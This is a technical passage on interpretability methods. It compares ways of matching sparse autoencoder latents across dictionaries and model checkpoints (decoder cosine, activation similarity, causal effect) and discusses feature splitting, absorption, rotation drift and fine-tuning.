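Both latents can have decoder direction g, so with ordinary ReLU encoders their decoder cosine can be 1 even if they never fire together. Their encoder cosine is (1 − M²)/(1 + M²), or −0.8 for M = 3, so comparing the encoder vectors as well would reveal the difference.

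The second construction uses two perpendicular features, g₁ and g₂, that always occur together with equal strength, so x = z(g₁ + g₂). One ReLU latent has g₁ as both its encoder and decoder vector, and another has g₂ as both. The two latents have a decoder cosine of 0 but an activation similarity of 1.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting produces latents with similar directions but different firing patterns. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength z, and another dictionary replaces it with several narrower latents. Each of these fires with the same strength z, but only on its own share of the inputs. Let m be the broad latent's mean squared activation and mᵢ that of part i. Wherever a part fires, it equals the broad latent, so the mean of their product is also mᵢ. Therefore

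activation similarity = mᵢ / √(m · mᵢ) = √(mᵢ / m)

If four latents split a broad latent equally, each has an activation similarity of 0.5 with the broad latent. All the latents in this model share one decoder vector, so every decoder cosine is 1.

If the broad latent fires on 2% of tokens with constant strength, its Pearson correlation with each of the four parts is 0.496, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects all four pairs. Between checkpoints, one-to-one matching by decoder cosine would suggest three births, while matching by correlation would suggest one death and four births. A simple test for splitting is to add up the activations of the suspected parts, because their sum reproduces the broad latent's profile exactly.

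The parts of a real split usually have somewhat different directions. In the discussion of Bussmann and Leask's post, a weekday latent from the 768-latent dictionary splits into latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152. The weekday latent's direction lies close to the average of the day directions. If seven day directions all have a cosine of c with each other, the cosine between their average and each day is

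√((1 + 6c) / 7)

For c = 0.5, the weight similarity is 0.76, which passes a threshold of 0.7, but the activation similarity is only 0.38 if all days are equally common. If the day directions were perpendicular, both similarities would be 0.38. The criteria therefore disagree about a split only when the narrower latents share much of their direction.

Absorption can make the two criteria err on different pairs. Take a dictionary with one latent for royal titles and another, with a perpendicular decoder vector, for the word "queen". Both fire on "queen". In a second dictionary, the general latent no longer fires on that word, and a combined latent writes both contributions there. Suppose the general activation on "queen" is always 1.5 times the specific one, and "queen" accounts for 60% of the general latent's squared activation. The formulas of Suvorikova and colleagues then give

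| First dictionary | Second dictionary | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal titles | Titles except "queen" | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Royal titles | "Queen", combined | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| "Queen" | Titles except "queen" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Queen" | "Queen", combined | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Under both criteria, Hungarian assignment matches the two general features with each other and the two "queen" features with each other. With a threshold of 0.7, however, only the general pair passes on decoder cosine, and only the "queen" pair passes on activation similarity.

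The training objective favors absorption even when the model has not changed. For each unit of the specific activation, the two separate latents have a sparsity penalty of 2.5 on "queen", while the combined latent has a penalty of √(1 + 1.5²), or 1.80, for the same reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the combined version has a lower penalty for every ratio of strengths. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places.

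### Decoder vectors that stay near their starting point

Decoder vectors can also agree because training has barely moved them from the same initial weights. *Feature Lottery?* compares a dictionary's random initial state with its finished state, for 2,048 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. After Hungarian assignment, the decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.895. In a TopK dictionary, activation similarity to the finished state started at 0.13, stayed flat for about 200 steps, and reached 0.92 by step 1,212. A decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 would have matched typical untrained latents with trained ones that fire on mostly different tokens.

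Activation similarity began at 0.67 in a ReLU dictionary with a sparsity penalty. About half of the dictionary's latents fire on each token, so even unrelated activation profiles overlap heavily.

The paper offers two explanations for the high decoder cosines. The first is that a large set of random vectors always contains a close partner for each vector, but the best match among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.13. The second is that training moves the decoder vectors little between the steps that reset their length to one. Resetting the length doesn't change a vector's direction, but small movement would explain the high cosines because most latents could match their own starting vectors.

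A small change in a latent's direction can still change what the latent represents. A vector with a cosine of 0.895 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.45 with a direction perpendicular to it. A random vector in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given feature, so the change can make a latent clearly sensitive to a feature it was previously perpendicular to. Changes in the encoder vector and bias can further affect how the latent fires.

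The same geometry inflates similarity between two trained dictionaries. Suppose both start from the same weights, and each decoder vector ends training with a cosine similarity of 0.895 to its initial value. If a latent's two decoder vectors moved in unrelated directions, their cosine similarity to each other is 0.895², or 0.80. The shared start alone keeps such pairs above 0.7 whenever each vector's similarity to its initial value exceeds 0.84.

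Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a dictionary works when its decoder vectors must stay near their random starting directions. They had noticed that after 5% of training, most decoder vectors in one dictionary were still close to where they started, although explained variance had already reached 0.80 and would end at 0.86. In the test, they let the encoder train freely but set a minimum cosine similarity between each decoder vector and its starting direction. After each training step, they moved any vector that had fallen below the minimum back to it.

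The next table gives their results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language Parisians speak. The last column is the square of the limit. Two dictionaries with the same start would have this value as their cosine if both reached the limit in unrelated directions.

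| Minimum cosine with the start | Explained variance | Causal editing score | Cosine from the shared start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.720 | – |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.728 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.90 |

The editing scores with no limit and with a limit of 0.80 differ by far less than the variation between seeds. Scores on automatic interpretability tests were also similar, at 0.90 without the limit and 0.88 with it.

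Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot show that a dictionary has found meaningful directions. They calculate that a random starting vector has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any given feature. But a decoder vector constrained to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. This freedom to move helps, since explained variance was only 0.43 when the decoder vectors were frozen at the same kind of random start.

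Shared initial weights can complicate matching because the part of a latent's decoder vector learned in training may be much smaller than the part inherited from initialization. A researcher who has kept the initial weights can subtract each decoder vector's component along its starting vector and compare only the remainders. Using different seeds avoids the shared component, but it also makes the two dictionaries more likely to learn different latents.

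### Similar firing with different directions

Two latents for different features can have identical activation profiles if the features always occur together in the comparison text. Suppose one latent responds to German and the other to legal language. If the German passages in the sample are also the only legal passages, both latents may fire on the same tokens, although the model represents the two properties along different directions.

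Separate latents are unlikely to form if the two features also coincide throughout the dictionary's training data. For x = z(g₁ + g₂), a single latent with direction (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and activation √2z gives the same reconstruction as two separate latents, with fewer active latents and a lower sparsity penalty. Separate latents need training text in which one feature sometimes occurs without the other, such as German novels and English statutes. A comparison sample that is narrower than the training data can then produce a false match.

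Broadening the sample lowers the activation similarity, but not always enough to prevent a false match. If the sample has equal amounts of German legal text, German novels and English statutes, and both latents fire at the same rate in the texts where they apply, half of each latent's activations still coincide. Their activation similarity is then 0.5, which is at the threshold that Stecher and colleagues use. On a fixed model, the low decoder cosine shows that the match is false. Between checkpoints, a low cosine is weaker evidence because the model's coordinates may have rotated.

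One dictionary may also merge features that another keeps separate. If two such features occur together with equal strength in the comparison text, the merged latent has an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder cosine of 0.71 with each separate latent. With three features, the cosine falls to 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject all three pairs, even though the merged latent writes everything that the three separate latents write together.

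Two latents can represent the same feature even when their decoder cosine is low. Bussmann and Leask assembled a dictionary from latents of several others, then retrained only the decoder vectors on 100 million tokens. The encoder vectors did not change, so each latent continued to fire on the same examples. After retraining, one latent's decoder vector had a cosine of 0.73 with its original, and another's had 0.74. Both latents still promoted largely the same next tokens. Their decoder vectors probably moved because the latents around them had changed, which altered the best direction for each to write. The firing pattern is a better guide to identity than the decoder direction in this case, although it is a worse one for German and legal text.

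### Which match preserves the effect on the output

A third way to compare latents is by how removing them changes the model's output. Let F be the function that turns an activation vector into the output, for example the scores of all possible next tokens. Removing latent i changes the output by

Δᵢ = F(x − hᵢdᵢ) − F(x)

The causal similarity of two latents is the uncentred cosine of these changes, where E denotes the average over token positions:

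causal similarity = E[Δᵢ · Δ′ⱼ] / √(E‖Δᵢ‖² · E‖Δ′ⱼ‖²)

If the latents' contributions are small, each change is approximately a linear function of the contribution:

Δᵢ ≈ −hᵢJ(x)dᵢ

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each entry of the activation vector. Now assume that this matrix is the same for every input, J(x) = J. The activations then separate from the directions:

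E[Δᵢ · Δ′ⱼ] = E[hᵢh′ⱼ] (Jdᵢ · Jd′ⱼ)

E‖Δᵢ‖² = E[hᵢ²] ‖Jdᵢ‖²

Dividing the first expression by the square root of the product of the two latents' mean squared changes gives the factorisation of Suvorikova and colleagues in the notation used here:

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdᵢ, Jd′ⱼ)

Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the causal similarity cannot exceed the activation similarity in size. Two latents that rarely fire together therefore cannot have similar effects when removed, however close their decoder vectors are. A low decoder cosine does not limit causal similarity in this way, because J can change the angle between the decoder vectors. If the Jacobian is constant, a low activation similarity is therefore stronger evidence against a match than a low decoder cosine.

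High activation similarity is not enough to establish a match, as the "queen" latents show. Suppose the output is a single number. One unit of the royal-title direction raises it by 1, and one unit of the separate "queen" direction lowers it by 1. The combined latent also contains the royal-title contribution, which is 1.5 times as strong, so it raises the output overall. It fires exactly when the original "queen" latent does, but their causal similarity is −1.

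Even latents that pass both thresholds can have opposite effects. Suvorikova and colleagues take two decoder vectors that share a large component u and differ by a small component in the direction of v:

d ∝ u + 0.1v and d′ ∝ u − 0.1v

If u and v are perpendicular and have length one, the decoder cosine is 0.98. If J maps u but not v to zero, only the difference between the latents reaches the output, and latents with identical activation profiles have a causal similarity of −1. This is an extreme case because later layers must discard almost everything the latents write. In the more ordinary case where J preserves angles, a pair whose decoder cosine and activation similarity are both 0.7 has a causal similarity of 0.49.

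The constant Jacobian is a strong assumption for a transformer, whose attention and feed-forward layers respond differently to different inputs. Suppose two latents have the same decoder vector and each fires with equal strength on 100 tokens, only 10 of which are shared. Their activation similarity is 0.1. If the output is sensitive to their direction only on the 10 shared tokens, their causal similarity is 1, which exceeds the limit set by the factorisation. Suvorikova and colleagues restore the limit by weighting each activation by the size of its first-order effect on the output at that position. This requires the Jacobian as well as the activations.

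The linear approximation can fail too. For F(a) = a + Ka³, the slope at a = 0 is 1, so the approximation predicts that removing a contribution of 1 changes the output by −1, but the true change is −1 − K. Suvorikova and colleagues bound this error in causal similarity in terms of the activations and the curvature of F, but they do not measure causal similarity in their experiments with trained dictionaries.

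Evidence from neighbouring layers also suggests that decoder cosines miss many causal relations. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, examined how latents in one layer of Pythia-160M affect latents in the next. Each case consisted of a latent in the residual stream, a latent in the output of the next feed-forward block, and a target latent in the residual stream after that block. They removed the feed-forward latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target's activation changed by at least two standard deviations.

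Of 38,125 combinations with strong effects, 88.0% had decoder cosines below 0.7 between the target and both of the other latents. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the share was 53.6%. Strong effects were still more common at high cosines. In Pythia, 70.2% of combinations had a strong effect when the feed-forward latent's cosine with the target was at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all combinations tested. These percentages are not error rates for matching dictionaries, because the latents influence one another and need not represent the same feature.

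Whether a decoder match is enough depends on the intervention. Removing a latent has an effect only where the latent fires. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the decoder vector wherever the researcher wants, whether or not the latent fires there. The latents for definite articles and possessives that Zhang and Wang describe steer the output in similar ways but rarely fire together. If they fired with equal strength, their activation similarity would be about 0.05, which is also the upper limit on their causal similarity under a constant Jacobian.

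In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal tests both interventions in a toy model whose features are known. The model had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute decoder cosine. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents were causally inert. They never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 were inert. Some inert matches had cosines as high as 0.9998, so a stricter threshold would not have excluded them.

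Part of this failure comes from ignoring the sign of the cosine. The toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, so a single latent matches both with an absolute cosine near 1. Because activations cannot be negative, the latent fires for only one of them. Its decoder vector can still steer the other feature if the researcher reverses the sign. In five such pairs, steering worked but removal had no effect. Using the signed cosine would have ruled out these matches. It would not have helped with the other cause, competition under TopK, which kept latents in the degraded dictionary from firing even when their directions were right.

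An audit of a published GPT-2 dictionary found the same problem on a small scale. Of 83 hand-written concepts, 7 had a matching latent, and 1 of those 7 latents was inert. With so few matches, the 95% confidence interval for the inert share runs from about 0.4% to 58%.

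## When a feature's direction moves but its function stays

On a fixed model, a low decoder cosine between two latents that fire together reflects how the dictionaries represent the model's features. Between checkpoints, the cosine may also be low because training moved a feature to a new direction without changing the inputs on which it fires. In that case, the weight-based criterion rejects a correct match, while the activation-based criterion accepts it.

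### A rotation of all activations

Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation vector x becomes x′ = Rx, where R is a rotation. The old dictionary fits the new checkpoint if its vectors turn in the same way:

e′ = Re, d′ = Rd

The encoder biases stay the same, and the constant offset c becomes Rc. Because a rotation preserves dot products, every latent receives the same input and fires exactly as before.

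If the activation space rotates by 60° between checkpoints, a latent with encoder and decoder vectors e = d = (1, 0) that rotates with it ends up with both vectors at (0.5, 0.87). The decoder cosine between the old and new latents is then 0.5. An activation vector (2, 0) becomes (1, 1.73), and the latent fires with strength 2 before and after the rotation. The activation correlation is 1, but matching with a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 would count the old latent as a death and the new one as a birth.

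In hundreds of dimensions, a rotation turns some directions further than others. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

average of d · Rd = 1 − ‖R − I‖² / 2n

where n is the number of dimensions and ‖R − I‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all entries of R − I. McCann fitted a rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia-70m run, at layer 3, and reports a distance of 16.81. With n = 512, the average cosine is 0.72. The shared rotation alone would therefore bring a typical direction close to the usual threshold of 0.7. For models trained from different seeds, the distance was about 32, which corresponds to an average cosine of zero.

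Crosscoders give further evidence of such movement: *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports features that rotate during training.

### Stretching

Activations can also stretch or shear. For any invertible matrix A with x′ = Ax, the converted dictionary has

d′ = Ad, e′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹e

The firing is again unchanged, but the encoder and decoder vectors now move differently. Suppose A triples the first axis, and a latent has e = d = (0.71, 0.71). Scaled to length one, the new decoder vector is (0.95, 0.32) and the new encoder vector is (0.32, 0.95). Each has a cosine of 0.89 with the original, but their cosine with each other has fallen from 1 to 0.6, whereas a pure rotation would have left it at 1. A change in a latent's encoder–decoder cosine can therefore be a sign of stretching, although interference from new neighbours can also cause it.

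Scaling the decoder vector back to length one multiplies the latent's activations by 2.24. A constant factor does not affect a correlation, but it can affect TopK, which compares activations across latents. Latents along strongly stretched directions displace others from the k largest, so some firing patterns can change even if the features have not.

### How far apart the checkpoints should be

A direction that turns gradually is easier to follow by its weights when checkpoints are closely spaced. The following table assumes a turn of 15° between neighbouring checkpoints. In one case, all turns lie in the same plane. In the other, each turn is towards a new direction perpendicular to all earlier ones, so the cosines multiply.

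| Steps between the compared checkpoints | Cosine, same plane | Cosine, unrelated turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 10 | −0.87 | 0.71 |

Every neighbouring pair easily passes a threshold of 0.7. After ten turns in one plane, the direction has moved by 150°, so a direct comparison of the first and last checkpoints would miss the match. If the function has not changed, the activation correlation is 1 however far apart the checkpoints are.

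Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They tracked the directions for four traits, including sycophancy, across 17 checkpoints spaced more closely early in training. Each direction was the difference between the average activations on text expressing the trait and on text expressing its opposite. Directions were similar between neighbouring checkpoints throughout, but the earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Dictionary training cannot explain this difference because the method did not use it. The text may explain part of it, because each checkpoint generated its own text.

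Spacing checkpoints more closely reduces the drift within each comparison, but not the differences between dictionary training runs. Suppose two dictionaries are trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, and their decoder vectors for the same feature have a cosine of 0.75. A drift of 15° lowers the expected cosine to 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.72, which barely passes the matching threshold. Using more checkpoints also adds comparisons at which a lineage can break.

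### Removing the movement that features share

A researcher can also undo a shared rotation before comparing the weights. The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. It takes the activation vectors xₜ and yₜ of two checkpoints at the same token positions, subtracts each checkpoint's mean, and finds the rotation (or reflection) R that minimises

Σ ‖Rxₜ − yₜ‖²

A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two orthogonal matrices and scaling factors, gives the solution. If Σ yₜxₜᵀ = USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. The researcher replaces each old decoder vector d with Rd and each encoder vector e with Re, then computes the cosines as usual. Fitting R requires running both checkpoints on text, so the weight-based criterion loses part of its compute advantage.

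Alignment by rotation removes only the movement that all features share. Suppose the whole space turns by 40°, and one feature moves another 25° in the same direction. Before alignment, that feature has a decoder cosine of 0.42, while others in the plane of rotation have 0.77. After alignment, that feature has 0.91 and the others have 1. If the features mostly moved separately, alignment would help little. A single rotation cannot match every feature's separate movement, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has only about 131,000 adjustable angles, while specifying separate directions for 32,768 latents takes almost 17 million numbers.

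McCann used one rotation to align Pythia-70m models trained with different seeds. After alignment, one model's dictionary reconstructed another model's activations well, but the activations of the same latent on the two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, up from less than 0.08 before alignment. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that individual latents have kept their function. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports that, for most of the pretrained networks it compared, a linear map predicted one network's activations better from another network's sparse latents than from that other network's raw activations. The paper attributes this to networks arranging their features in different ways. Both results come from comparing different models, and checkpoints of one run should be easier to align.

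The fitted rotation can also be misleading in directions where the activations hardly vary, because the data determine the fit only within the subspace that the activations span. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) explains this in a study of classifiers, where the undetermined part of the rotation had almost no effect on the results. It may matter more in McCann's toy model of bracket sequences. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the fitted rotation was furthest from the identity at the input embedding, with a distance of 10.4 in 64 dimensions. McCann interprets this as drift concentrated at the input, but the old dictionary still explained at least 90% of the variance there without any correction.

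The toy model has nine meaningful tokens and six dimensions for position, so its input vectors span at most about 15 dimensions. A rotation that leaves those 15 unchanged and turns the other 49 at random would have a distance of about √98, or 9.9, so most of the apparent drift could be arbitrary. For neighbouring checkpoints, a safer fit would turn only the directions in which the activations vary.

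Without alignment, drift can look like the emergence of new features. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used Procrustes alignment to compare Pythia models of different sizes. But to study training, they applied the dictionary from Pythia-12B's final checkpoint to 24 earlier ones, and they describe no alignment for this step. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active in the first 1,000 steps, compared with more than 99% at the end. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000.

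The concepts may have formed during this period, or earlier checkpoints may have represented them along different directions, which could leave latents defined in the final checkpoint's coordinates inactive. Fitting a rotation for each checkpoint would test the second explanation, at least for the movement that features share.

### Firing and direction in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a feature's function can settle before its direction does. They matched latents by activation correlation alone across seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They counted a feature as persistent if its lineage was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

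Stecher and colleagues compared each persistent feature's activation profile and decoder vector with their final versions. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the activation correlations were already high, but the decoder cosines were close to those of random directions. The cosines then rose over the rest of training. Similarly, changes in firing between neighbouring checkpoints had reached their late-training level by step 1,000, while changes in direction kept shrinking.

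To test how much the directions matter, Stecher and colleagues put the decoder vectors from step 1,000 into the final dictionaries and left everything else unchanged. They measured the rise in the model's prediction loss in nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms:

| Change to the persistent features | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors from step 1,000 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
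| Encoder vectors from step 1,000 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Features removed | +0.90 | +0.52 |

They conclude that the later adjustment of decoder directions accounts for most of these features' importance to the model.

Transplanting the old decoder vectors did slightly more harm than removing the features, which simple geometry can explain. If the old and new vectors have length one and a cosine of c, the transplant causes a squared error of 2 − 2c for a latent that fires with strength 1. Removing the latent's contribution causes a squared error of 1. The transplant is therefore worse whenever c is below 0.5, whether the vectors differ because of drift or because of dictionary training. The result shows that the final model needs the final directions, but not why they differ from the old ones.

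The transplant may also provide little evidence about most persistent features. In Pythia-160M, removing 19 of the 51, which mostly respond to broken characters and other fragments, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001.

The way Stecher and colleagues selected features also partly guarantees their result. A lineage continues only if its firing stays similar from one checkpoint to the next, but its direction can change. Of the 3,198 latents active at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, only 37 belonged to lineages that became persistent. The other 14 persistent features formed later, so the claim that firing had settled by step 1,000 cannot apply to them. Linking latents by decoder cosine would instead have selected features with stable directions, whose firing could change.

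Stecher and colleagues may also have used the decoder vectors to select features. Their formal definition of a persistent feature includes only the matches, but a table caption in the appendix also lists a "monotonically sharpening decoder" among the criteria. The survival figures also suggest an additional filter. Among the quarter of latents that fired most broadly at step 1,000, 43% survived to the end, which would be about 340 lineages, but only 37 persistent features were present at all six checkpoints. If the decoder criterion applied, they selected features partly for the rising cosines they then report.

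Stecher and colleagues also used six properties of latents' firing at step 1,000 to predict which latents would become persistent. The AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M, and broad firing was one of the best predictors. Latents that fire often are easier to match, so the prediction may partly reflect the matching procedure. None of the six properties describes the decoder vector, so the test does not show that firing predicts persistence better than direction does.

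The decoder cosines reflect both drift and differences between dictionary training runs. According to the stated settings, each dictionary trained on about 256,000 activation vectors. Ghosh and colleagues found poor agreement on frozen models even though their smallest budget with this result was roughly 20 times larger. Stecher and colleagues repeated their study with new seeds and found similar numbers of persistent features. But they report no decoder cosines for two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint, so it is unclear how low the cosines would have been without drift.

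However, differences between training runs do not easily explain the rise in cosines between neighbouring checkpoints. All the dictionaries had the same training budget, so if the model's directions had not moved, the cosines should have stayed roughly level, unless dictionaries become more reproducible as the model matures. Together with McCann's measurements, the rise makes some real drift likely.

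The size of the shift is less certain. McCann's rotation preserved an average cosine of 0.72 from step 3,000 onwards, far above the near-random values that Stecher and colleagues found for step 1,000. The difference could come from training between those steps, the different models, features that moved separately, or dictionary training.

### Separating drift from differences between training runs

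Training two dictionaries with different seeds at each checkpoint would allow a researcher to estimate the drift. Suppose each decoder vector consists of the feature's true direction plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the drift. Let w₁ and w₂ be the decoder cosines between the two seeds at the first and second checkpoints, and let b be the decoder cosine between checkpoints. Then

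cosine of the drift ≈ b / √(w₁w₂)

For example, if w₁ = 0.60, w₂ = 0.80 and b = 0.35, the estimate is 0.51, a drift of about 60°. If b were 0.69, the estimate would be almost exactly 1, yet the pair would fail a threshold of 0.7 on b even though the model's direction had not moved. Repeating the calculation after Procrustes alignment would show how much drift remains after removing the shared movement.

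All these comparisons should match latents by their activations, because matching by decoder cosine would favour pairs whose directions had moved little. The formula also assumes that a feature has one true direction, so it does not suit the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, which seem to divide recurring subspaces differently in each run.

The seed pairs need the same settings as the main study. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active latents per token, but almost none were with 256. The paper also predicts stability from six statistics of a single dictionary, with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. A study that cannot train extra dictionaries could use such a prediction to identify latents whose decoder vectors are unlikely to reproduce.

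Run-to-run baselines are also useful in studies of fine-tuning. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares a model before and after supervised fine-tuning by measuring the overlap between graphs built from dictionary latents. The baseline is the variation among 15 pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning reduced the overlap by 15.9 standard deviations relative to this baseline, and by 16.4 when random directions replaced the trained dictionary. The model had clearly changed, but the test cannot show which features persisted, because it works equally well with random directions.

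### Fine-tuning that turns a direction

Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will rotate the decoder directions of persistent features while preserving the features' function. Linear probes can partly test this without training or matching dictionaries, because labelled examples define each probe's direction.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model fine-tuned on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also measured the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. Fine-tuning turned this direction by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the main set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

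After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's text, 38 control directions, based on properties such as prompt length, turned about as far as the safety direction. A shared rotation could explain this, but so could features moving separately by similar amounts, and Tsatsos did not fit a shared rotation.

When a feature's direction turns by an angle θ, a simple model predicts that the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the new model's separation between safe and unsafe prompts. For the models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's text, the predicted fraction is 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn lay in directions that the probes ignore. Still, separating safe from unsafe prompts is a looser test of unchanged function than reproducing an activation profile.

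If a feature's direction turns by 35°, its cosine with the original direction is 0.82, which would pass a decoder threshold of 0.7. But if matching features from two seeds on the same model have a cosine of only 0.80, the expected cosine across checkpoints falls to 0.66 and the match fails. The measured angle also depends on the choice of coordinates. Tsatsos divided each entry of the activation vectors by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, the cosines for one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the prompts, because a few very large entries dominated.

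### Fixed directions that fire on new inputs

In the opposite case, a feature keeps its direction but fires on different inputs. It then meets a matching criterion based on decoder cosine similarity but fails one based on activation correlation. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning mainly works this way, and uses "feature drift" to mean a change in when features fire rather than in their directions.

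Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Unexplained variance rose by about 7% to 8%, and most of the increase came from switching the text from web pages to conversations. They then ran both versions of each model on identical web text and selected the tokens on which the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total. The sets of active latents on these tokens had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5, but the dictionaries could still reconstruct much of what had changed.

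A case study of refusals in Gemma 2 2B selected the 64 latents that responded most to harmful rather than harmless requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five latents appeared in both sets. The decoder vectors in each set were then combined to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing the chat set's approximation reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while removing the base set's reduced it only to about 0.7. The latents that became active in the chat model therefore help to control its refusals. Some of the difference between the sets could come from the prompts, which ended with a chat template for the chat model and a newline for the base model.

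A fixed dictionary cannot fully distinguish this case from a change of function along an unchanged direction. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 60° while its function stays the same. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the old encoder vector would then receive an input of 1 instead of 2. Its latent might drop out of the k largest, and a latent closer to the new direction might fire instead. The dictionary would show changed firing along unchanged directions, even though the feature had moved and kept its function. This can happen even when reconstruction is good, because a large dictionary may have other latents near the new direction.

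A researcher could decide between the explanations by training a second dictionary on the later model. A latent with the old activation profile but a new decoder vector would indicate that the direction moved. If the decoder vector is the old one and the activation profile is new, that would indicate a changed function, as long as seed pairs rule out dictionary training as the cause. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has the same ambiguity, since it also uses a fixed dictionary and defines drift as the change in a latent's average activation.

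Small changes in the activations can produce large changes in a fixed dictionary's latents. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activation vectors before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96, but the cosine similarity between their latent activations fell as low as 0.557. The paper interprets this as a hidden rewriting of the model's representations.

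Geometry may explain part of the gap. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.96, the second has a component of length 0.28 perpendicular to the first. If one dominant direction accounts for 90% of a unit vector's squared length, the rest of the vector has a length of about 0.32. The vector can therefore change by almost as much as everything outside its dominant direction, even when the cosine is 0.96. The sparsity rule can add to the difference by switching latents near its cut-off on or off.

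### Comparing effects on the output across checkpoints

Researchers can also compare latents without aligned coordinates by removing each one from its own model and measuring how the next-token scores change. These changes are comparable because the scores have the same meaning at every checkpoint that uses the same vocabulary.

If the activations rotate and the later layers adjust to keep the outputs the same, the Jacobian J becomes J′ = JR⁻¹. The effect of the new decoder vector is then

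J′d′ = JR⁻¹Rd = Jd

Two latents from different checkpoints can have the same effect even if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions is 0.5. If later layers learn to use a feature differently, its effect can also change while its direction and firing stay the same.

Transplanting an old decoder vector d into a new model is a different test, because it measures the effect J′d = JR⁻¹d, which generally differs from the original effect Jd. The large degradation that Stecher and colleagues measured after transplanting is therefore compatible with features having exactly the same effects as before when each is measured in its own model.

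Some old directions still work in later models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added directions from early checkpoints to the activations of the final OLMo-3 chat model, and its responses shifted towards the corresponding traits. Directions from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects. Steering this way is a more lenient test than transplanting a decoder vector. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction still adds 30% of its length in that direction, and the experiment measured only how strongly the responses expressed a trait. A transplanted decoder vector has to reproduce the latent's exact contribution, and at a cosine of 0.3 it would cause a larger reconstruction error than removing the latent.

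*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the OLMo-3 result as evidence of behavioural transfer, not geometric identity. Successful steering also does not show that the early and late directions respond to the same inputs. Testing that would require running both checkpoints on the same text and comparing the activations along each checkpoint's own direction.

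## Methods that fix a feature's identity during training

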